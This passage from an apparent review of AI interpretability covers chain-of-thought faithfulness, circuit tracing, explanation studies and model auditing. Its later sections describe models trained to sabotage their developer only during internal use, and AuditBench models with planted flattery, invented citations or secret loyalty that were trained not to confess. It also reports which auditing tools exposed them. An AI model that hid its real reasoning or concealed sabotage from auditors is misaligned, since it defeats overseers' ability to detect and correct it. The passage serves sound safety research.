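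Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can mislead. A model may justify an answer that it had already fixed. It may need the extra passes that writing gives it, while the words themselves play no part in the computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader can't see. Hint tests can reveal only the first. Researchers look for the other two by deleting or altering steps or rewording the text, then checking whether the answer changes or gets worse. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the companies had reported tests for all three. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was less faithful in some scenarios than a model from the previous generation.

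### Which written steps made a difference

Even if the text includes every important influence, a reader still has to work out which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

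Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing. They could also see how the changed target would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Accuracy did not detectably differ with AI experience, scientific background or time spent on the question. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

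In one example, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The target depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote that it should perhaps find something else first. The model still wrote the target without an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, presumably because the problem also states the length.

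This example suggests a narrower conclusion than Levy and colleagues' claim that people misunderstand how models use language. The experiment tested what determines the next sentence, and a filler phrase can do that without affecting the solution. People who looked for the source of the number were following the argument, which is usually what a reader wants to know about. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses any fact that the text gives twice, a weakness shared by tests that erase one input at a time. Still, participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance, so their intuitions about Qwen-3 misled them.

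Other researchers have asked which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests on 16 models, which involved deleting each sentence in turn, presenting each sentence alone, and shuffling the order. If the answer depends on every step, deleting a sentence should often change the answer, and no single sentence should be enough to recover it. OpenAI's o4-mini came close to this pattern on five of six tasks, where deleting a sentence changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time and a single sentence was enough at most 2% of the time. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, deletion changed the answer only 24% of the time. For most of the models, the answers hardly depended on any one step, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative.

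### Evidence that falls short of an explanation

Many researchers nonetheless treat written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use written reasoning also present it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. They argue against treating written reasoning as an explanation, mainly because it is often unfaithful.

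Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers. For example, it may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments is probably not what produced the answer. Models that reason at length before answering did this less often, but still did it.

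METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning can leave things out and still be good evidence. The paper compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. To succeed at a task that takes several steps, a model has to write at least some of them down. It has no need to write anything about a task simple enough for a single pass through the network, so it is unsurprising that a model would leave out a professor's opinion.

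To test this, METR gave three models difficult maths problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

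That result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR accepts reasoning that either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. If a clue reads "7 + 8 × 2", reasoning that attributes the multiplication to a dream and then adds 7 would pass. The reader could follow the arithmetic but would be wrong about where the numbers came from. When METR counted only reasoning that acknowledged the clue, the models were unreliable even on complicated clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

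METR's argument is convincing for the models it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3), but it applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and their number is shrinking. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Following the process on those tasks requires looking inside the network.

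### Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for circuits. A circuit is a graph of the components that together produce a behaviour and of their causal influence on one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that knowing what information a network represents is not enough to explain its behaviour, because behaviour arises from many components acting together across layers.

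In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding such graphs, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example was the prompt "36+59=". The model gives the right answer, 95, without written reasoning, so the calculation happens entirely inside the network.

The researchers could not simply read off which neurons were active, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first. It has far more units, called features, but only a few of them are active at once, and each tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as numbers close to 36 or numbers that end in 9. Anthropic calls the result a replacement model. The tracing then goes as follows:

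1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
3. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group the similar ones that remain.
4. Label each group by looking at other texts that activate it.
5. Suppress or strengthen a group inside the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

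For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for a sum of roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, so that a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but a sum that is within five of 92 and ends in 5 must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct, so a person who believed the explanation would predict the model's answer. But the traced computation contains no carrying. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever means gave the right next token.

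The example is good evidence that a model's account of its own process can be false even when the question is trivial and the answer is right. It does not show that reasoning written before the answer is false. If the model had first written out the carrying step by step, it might well have used what it wrote to get the answer.

### What a replacement model leaves out

A replacement model, like any stand-in for a black box, differs from the original. Anthropic's version copies the parts of each layer that transform information at one position in the text, but not attention, which moves information between positions. Instead, the researchers reuse the attention pattern from the original model's run and hold it fixed. The graph can therefore show that information about the 59 reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there.

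The features also fail to reproduce everything that the copied parts do. A replacement model that Anthropic built for a smaller network, when run by itself, produced the same next token as the original only about half the time. For a single prompt, the researchers correct the difference by adding terms that they mark in the graph as unexplained. They also remove weak connections, which simplifies the graph further. Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

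These are serious gaps, but Anthropic's method handles them better than many post-hoc methods do. LIME, for example, leaves out the model's intermediate steps. A circuit graph includes them and marks the part of the computation it doesn't cover, and the last stage of the procedure tests the rest on the original model. If suppressing the features for the last digit changes the last digit of the answer and little else, the model does use that path, even if the graph has missed others.

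### Several circuits for one behaviour

Competing graphs can all pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation, and found many that met the standards. Different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's causal structure.

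A network that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could work in at least two ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" and return 1 if it finds either. Both procedures give the right answer for all four possible inputs, and a network with enough spare units could run both. A researcher who isolated the units for one procedure would find that they reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and so would a colleague who isolated the units for the other. Each could publish a correct circuit but wrongly conclude that it is the network's only mechanism.

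Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the number of alternatives to the addition graph is unknown. There is some reason to expect alternatives, because a large network has more room for duplicate paths than a small one. However, researchers can insist that an explanation do more than reproduce the behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence.

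How much other circuits matter depends on the claim. The finding that suppressing certain features changes the last digit of an answer holds however many other circuits exist. But a claim to have explained how the model adds covers the whole process, so it needs evidence that no other path contributes.

### What a model is in a position to report

A language model may be able to describe only some of its computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to identify which parts it can describe. The method, called the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers measure how a change in the network's internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, and average the effect over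 many contexts. If a pattern of activity makes the word "Paris" more likely later on, whatever the surrounding text, the model is in a position to say "Paris", even if it never does.

They argue that the patterns they find in this way form a small, privileged set that the model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, while most of its processing runs automatically outside the set. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain, where people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the activity that keeps them upright. The comparison draws on global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) comments on the work from the standpoint of that theory and places the reportable set in a band of the network's middle layers. Their commentary came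 out of several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and the paper changed during that time partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication.

The result would explain how a model can be right about some of its steps and wrong about others. The two addition paths may lie outside the reportable set, but the 2025 experiment was done before the tool needed to check this existed. Even when a model can report something, it may not do so accurately. In the hint tests, the hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model could easily repeat, yet its reasoning often leaves the hint out.

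### Complete understanding, or enough for a task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about its goals, and the word "mechanistic" is ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguish four uses of the word. In the narrower technical sense, mechanistic research makes claims about causes inside a model. In the broader technical sense, it is any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, or loosely to the whole field of interpretability. Tracing the addition circuit is mechanistic in all four senses. Training a small classifier to detect a topic from a network's activity is mechanistic in the broader technical sense, but it does not necessarily show that the model uses what the classifier detects.

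For years, the ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer networks completely, as an engineer might recover source code from a compiled program. In late 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from this goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem that stands in for the real one and has a checkable result. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

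*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to deal with a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested. Simple steering, or adding a chosen pattern to the network's activity while it runs, worked better than more complex methods and didn't require the full circuit.

The change provoked objections. One commenter on the team's post argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible before he invented it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises using interpretability tools while judging them only by whether some chosen measure improves.

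Steering can change a model's behaviour, and a classifier can flag it, without anyone following the process that produces it. This is reasonable if the goal is only to change or flag the behaviour, and it may be the only option, given how little of a network anyone can currently trace. But success at these tasks is then not evidence that anyone understands the model. A team that judges a classifier only by its score has no reason to ask what the classifier responds to. If it had learned a shortcut, such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them, the team would probably find out only when it met cases where the shortcut failed.

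## Detecting a model's errors

Some definitions count finding a model's mistakes as part of understanding it. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) quotes a definition from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in which explainable systems give reasons for their outputs, "characterize their strengths and weaknesses" and convey how they will behave in future.

Some experiments test whether explanations help people detect a model's errors. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs that Ribeiro and colleagues, the developers of LIME, used in 2016. In the first, people see the outputs and explanations of a model with a known fault. The researchers check whether people identify the wrong reason behind the outputs and whether they would trust the model in the real world. In the second, people see explanations from two models that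 do about equally well on test data, only one of which has the fault, and choose the model they prefer. An explanation succeeds in these tests if it exposes the fault, even if people can't use it to predict the model's next output.

### Wrong outputs, unsound rules and future failures

People use "error" to mean at least three things, and a person might be able to detect one but not the others.

A wrong output is the simplest, such as the apartment model's price for a one-bedroom flat that sold for $541,000 less.

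An unsound rule can produce correct outputs. A classifier that recognises wolves by snow correctly labels every wolf that stands in snow, so someone who checked those labels would find nothing wrong. To detect the fault, a person has to find out that the classifier relies on snow and know that wolves also live where there isn't any.

A future failure is one that nobody has yet observed, and perhaps nobody has thought of. Someone who knows that the classifier relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky on a ski slope a wolf, without having seen it make that mistake. Rogha, following Doshi-Velez and Kim, gives self-driving cars as a case where such predictions matter, because nobody can check every possible output for errors.

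Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose using interpretability in three situations. When people have already observed bad behaviour, it can help them find and repair the cause. When the output looks fine, it can reveal that the model reached it by a faulty mechanism. When nobody has a particular failure in mind, it can suggest which inputs are likely to make the model fail.

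Using interpretability to repair a model starts after someone has noticed that an output is wrong, so it does little to help a doctor who doesn't know whether to believe a model's diagnosis. Researchers have studied this problem separately, in experiments on how people use advice.

### What a doctor could see in the pneumonia model

The best-known example of an unsound rule is that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the asthma rule came from a less accurate system that learned readable rules. Patients with asthma had died less often because they received extra care, usually in an intensive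 care unit.

The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same thing from the same records. They knew how to fix it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

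For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They trained a model that adds up separate contributions:

risk score = constant + (one term for each feature) + (one term for each of ten pairs of features)

The model has 56 terms, and a reader can view each as a graph. The graph for age, for example, runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 or older.

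The graph for asthma showed a lower score for patients who had it, which anyone could see without medical training. To recognise this as a fault, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and to explain it, they had to know something about how hospitals treat such patients. The graph for cancer looked much the same except that it went up, as a doctor would expect, so the graphs alone could not show which term was sound.

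Test accuracy could not distinguish them either. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The asthma term did not hurt the score, because asthma patients in the test set had received the same extra care. The fault would show up only in records of asthma patients whom doctors had sent home, and creating such records on purpose would be unethical.

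Other graphs suggested errors but did not confirm them. The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing the terms. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat in the middle. They found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records used zero for normal or unmeasured rates.

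The researchers already knew about the asthma rule by 2015, so finding it again is weak evidence that readers notice unsound rules. The original discovery and the later suspicions about lung disease and chest pain are better evidence, although no one has counted the faults that readers missed.

Caruana (2017) concluded in a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients, even if it does extremely well on test data. But a person could also have caught the asthma rule in a black box, by adding asthma to some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. With only 46 features, testing all of them this way would be practical. The method is less reliable than reading a graph, since a network may treat asthma differently depending on the patient's other features, and a few trials could miss that. It is also of little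 use when the inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually, but a model that works on pixels has no comparable graph to read either.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

A doctor who looks at the asthma graph knows what the model does with asthma. A statement about what some part of a neural network does is only a hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues want such hypotheses to meet three scientific standards:

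- A *falsifiable* claim is one that a test could show to be wrong. "This neuron makes the model choose masculine words" implies that switching it off will change those words.
- A *reproducible* claim holds when researchers repeat the analysis, and for inputs unlike the ones they started with.
- A *predictive* claim states in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

A program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish illustrates the standards. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor", and the program writes the masculine "El doctor". The translation is correct, but the program may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men.

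Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that causes the program to write "el". The neuron is active for every doctor and every man in the data, since these are the same people. The program is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but not if it responds to men, because then the text supplies the gender. To find out which, researchers need sentences about a female doctor and about a man with another job. Activity for the female doctor but not for the man would point to bias. Lee and colleagues concede that both interpretations could count as reproducible and that only their different predictions about new cases can decide between them.

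Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against the standards, and none meets all three. Attention weights meet none. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to base its output on features that experts have named, yield falsifiable claims but not predictive ones. Classifiers that detect information in a network's activity are reproducible, but they rate only "maybe" on the other two standards. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label, fail the reproducibility standard, partly because the features depend on the text used to find them. In one case, researchers using chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, not measurements.

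The standards seem right for a final claim that a model has a particular fault, but too strict for the hunch that leads to it. A heat map that highlights the snow behind a wolf establishes very little by itself, but it can prompt someone to paste the wolf onto a lawn and see whether the label changes. The result of that experiment is the evidence for the claim. The experiment is needed because a model may not use a suspected shortcut. In some well-known data sets for judging whether two sentences contradict each other, a model can do well after seeing only one of the sentences. Lee and colleagues describe later work which found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on that shortcut.

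### Hits, false alarms and reliance

Researchers have to count two kinds of mistake to measure how well people detect wrong outputs. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer flags the ones she thinks are wrong.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Her false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she flags, 18 out of 90, or 20%. Neither figure means much without the other, because someone who flagged every output would have a hit rate of 100%.

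Only 8 of her 26 flags (31%) are correct, and this share depends on how common errors are. If the model made 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and her two rates stayed the same, she would flag 8 wrong outputs and 198 right ones, so only 4% of her flags would be correct. Overall accuracy would also mislead. She judges 80 of the 100 outputs correctly, while a reviewer who never flagged anything would judge 90 correctly but catch no errors.

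Whether her flags improve the final answers depends on what she does next. Of the 74 outputs she did not flag, 72 are right. If she accepts those 74 and replaces the other 26 with her own answers, she needs to get at least 19 of the 26 right to beat the model's 90. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) shows that "appropriate reliance" has two meanings. In the more common one, which the paper calls outcome-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if they accept the model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. By this definition, the reviewer relies appropriately in 80 cases, too much in the 2 where she missed an error, and too little in the 18 where she flagged a right output.

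Fok and Weld object that this definition makes appropriateness depend on luck. Suppose a model rates two identical loan applications as safe, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Accepting the model's advice was then appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though nobody could have told them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person accepts the model's output whenever the model can be expected to do better than they would. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a model that is right 99.999% of the time has relied on it appropriately even when it fails.

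The strategy-graded definition is fairer to the person, but it is a weaker test of error detection, because a person can satisfy it by comparing two track records and then accepting every output without reading it. The hit and false-alarm rates better measure how well the person detects errors.

### Judging a whole model from its explanations

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people could use heat maps to recognise a faulty model. They had 54 participants act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's labels and one of three types of heat map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

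The median ratings with the three types of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 1, 2 and 1 for a classifier trained with wrong labels. But participants mostly said they rejected the second classifier because its answers were wrong, and they rejected two other broken classifiers for the same reason. People who know dogs can spot such wrong answers without a map.

The harder case was a classifier that relied on the background. Separate measurements confirmed that heat maps for such a classifier highlight the background, and most participants noticed that the map did not mark the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the classifier. Many saw the evidence in the maps but did not treat it as a reason to reject the classifier.

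*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The researchers trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag in the corner of an image. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal switched its answer to the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They told one group of participants about the possible signals but not the other.

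Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a heat map, the training examples that most influenced the output, or a concept test, which measures how much an output depends on a feature named in advance. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale of 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
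| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with the concept test rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know the signal. The medians are slightly more encouraging, since uninformed people with heat maps or concept tests gave the faulty model a 3, one point lower than the sound one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so it isn't a recommendation against selling the model.

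Heat maps also produced false alarms. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For one common method applied to tagged dog photographs, maps from the faulty classifier scored 0.71, while maps from the sound classifier, which ignored the tag, scored 0.76. A person who took a highlighted tag as a sign of a fault would therefore have suspected both classifiers.

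*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a measure that can compare every type of explanation on that task. But even if explanations differ between a sound model and a faulty one, someone with only one model has to recognise the difference without seeing the other's explanation.

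### Doctors with a biased adviser

The participants in these studies may have lacked the expertise to object to what they saw. In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested people with that expertise. They recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

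The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without a prediction, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% with predictions and explanations from a standard model. It fell by 11.3% with predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

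These clinicians were more accurate without the biased model's advice than with it, so ignorance of medicine does not explain the result. However, each saw only six predictions, which gave them little opportunity to learn how the model behaved, and they assessed written cases rather than patients. Doctors who worked with a biased model for months might learn to recognise its errors, or might stop checking its predictions.

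Gagan Bansal and colleagues published related experiments on human–AI teams in 2021. According to Fok and Weld, people in one task judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with the influential words highlighted, and in another they answered logic questions with written reasons from the model. The teams did better than people or the model alone. But they also did so when people saw only the model's recommendation and a number for its confidence, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations.

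### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Explanations often fail to help people catch wrong outputs. Fok and Weld's theory is that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the model reached its output.

Their clearest example is a maze. A model predicts whether a route connects the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This can help even if the model is less accurate than the person, because the person can accept the routes that work and solve the remaining mazes alone. The check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because a valid route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

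Highlighted words can also help a reader check a model's answer, but they don't always. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence with that fact in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights "wowed" and "engaging", the reader still has to read the whole review to check, because it might turn negative at the end.

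An explanation might also help by revealing that the model's reasons were bad, for example if a program that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, so the explanation raises no suspicion. A model can also reach a right answer for bad reasons, and the person may then wrongly reject it. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

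They support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments, including the apartment experiment. They judge that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of the tasks. In 21 of those, the team showed no complementary performance, meaning it did not outperform both the person and the model. It did in the other three, including Bansal's two, but it is unclear whether the explanations contributed. The team outperformed both on all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification.

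The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were published, and the successful tasks differ from the rest in other ways. People can recognise the right answer to a maze or a trivia question, but nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. A fairer test would change only the explanation. Fok and Weld suggest one in which a model has to pick the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing the shortest route to the chosen exit will not help people much, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three will.

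The theory fits the clinical trial well. Knowing why a model diagnosed pneumonia doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient has it. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, published after the trial, Jabbour called for better tools to explain a model's decisions to clinicians. If Fok and Weld are right, clearer explanations will not help much unless they also give the doctor something to check in the patient.

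But verifying a model's answers doesn't reveal an unsound rule if the rule has so far given right answers. Fok and Weld accept this. They limit their argument to individual decisions and say that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging and auditing.

Faithfulness therefore matters more for finding faults in a model than for checking a single prediction. A buyer can look up the three similar sales the estate agent cited and check the apartment model's price against them, even though the agent wasn't describing how the model reached that price. An account of the pneumonia model that cited similar patients and left out asthma might also have helped a doctor judge one prediction, but it would have hidden the fault from anyone inspecting the model before use.

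### Auditing models with planted defects

Developers of language models mostly face unsound rules and future failures, because a model can behave well in nearly every conversation and badly in a few. In 2026, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or answering questions unhelpfully. The models generally did this only when used inside the company, so an auditor who tested them in other settings could easily have missed it. Anthropic used the models in a blind auditing game, a format that Marks and colleagues had used in 2025, to test whether its audits would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company.

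Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger collection so that researchers could compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and being secretly loyal to a country, in copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

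The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
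| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in unusual situations, where it may reveal something it has been trained to withhold when it answers as an assistant. None of them requires looking inside the model. Tools that examine or change the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting it. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

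Some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes ignored a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or did not turn its findings into a correct guess. The human testers in the 2020 study had a similar problem with heat maps that correctly highlighted the background. Researchers who check only whether a tool's output contains evidence of a fault will therefore overestimate how many faults the tool helps people find.

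These success rates are for an AI auditor with ten guesses per model, and a person with the same tools might do better or worse. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the tests could not measure a false-alarm rate. The auditor would have made ten guesses about a sound model too, and someone would have had to investigate each one.

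## Whether the three abilities rise and fall together

Simple cases show that a person can have one of the three abilities without another. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens, and whether a change that improves one ability can damage another. If people who can predict a model's output can usually also follow its process and catch its errors, it hardly matters which ability a definition of interpretability names. Researchers could then test whichever is easiest to test, normally prediction, and assume the others.

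### One ability without another

A clerk who has sent thousands of applications to a lender's secret model may be able to predict nearly every decision without being able to explain her predictions. She has never seen how the model works and may not know which facts it uses.

People can sometimes follow every step of a long computation without being able to predict its results quickly. For example, one program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It returns the number of steps, which is 10 for 26, 111 for 27 and 18 for 28. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can check all 111 steps for 27, but that doesn't give them a quick way to tell that the program will return 23 for 25. They could run the rule by hand, so whether they can "predict" the program depends on how much time the definition allows.

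Someone can also catch errors without being able to predict outputs or follow the decision process. Suppose a program factorises 8,051 and returns 83 × 97. Multiplying the two numbers takes a minute and would expose a wrong answer. The person checking probably couldn't have predicted the factors, and they don't need to know whether the program tried one divisor after another or used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7².

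Finally, a person can predict a model's outputs and follow its decision process but still be unable to detect its errors. For example, someone who knows no medicine could read the pneumonia model's graph for asthma without seeing that the model is wrong.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) generalize this last case. They distinguish the right answer for an input, *f*(*x*), from the model's answer, *g*(*x*), and define the model's error *z*(*x*) as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Most explanations are derived from *g*. Suppose two worlds have exactly the same trained model, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous in one and milder in the other. The model's outputs and explanations are the same in both worlds, so a person who knows nothing else about asthma can't tell which world they are in, or whether the model is wrong. Chen, Feng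 and colleagues conclude that, without some assumption about what people already know, explanations may improve their understanding of the model but not of its errors.

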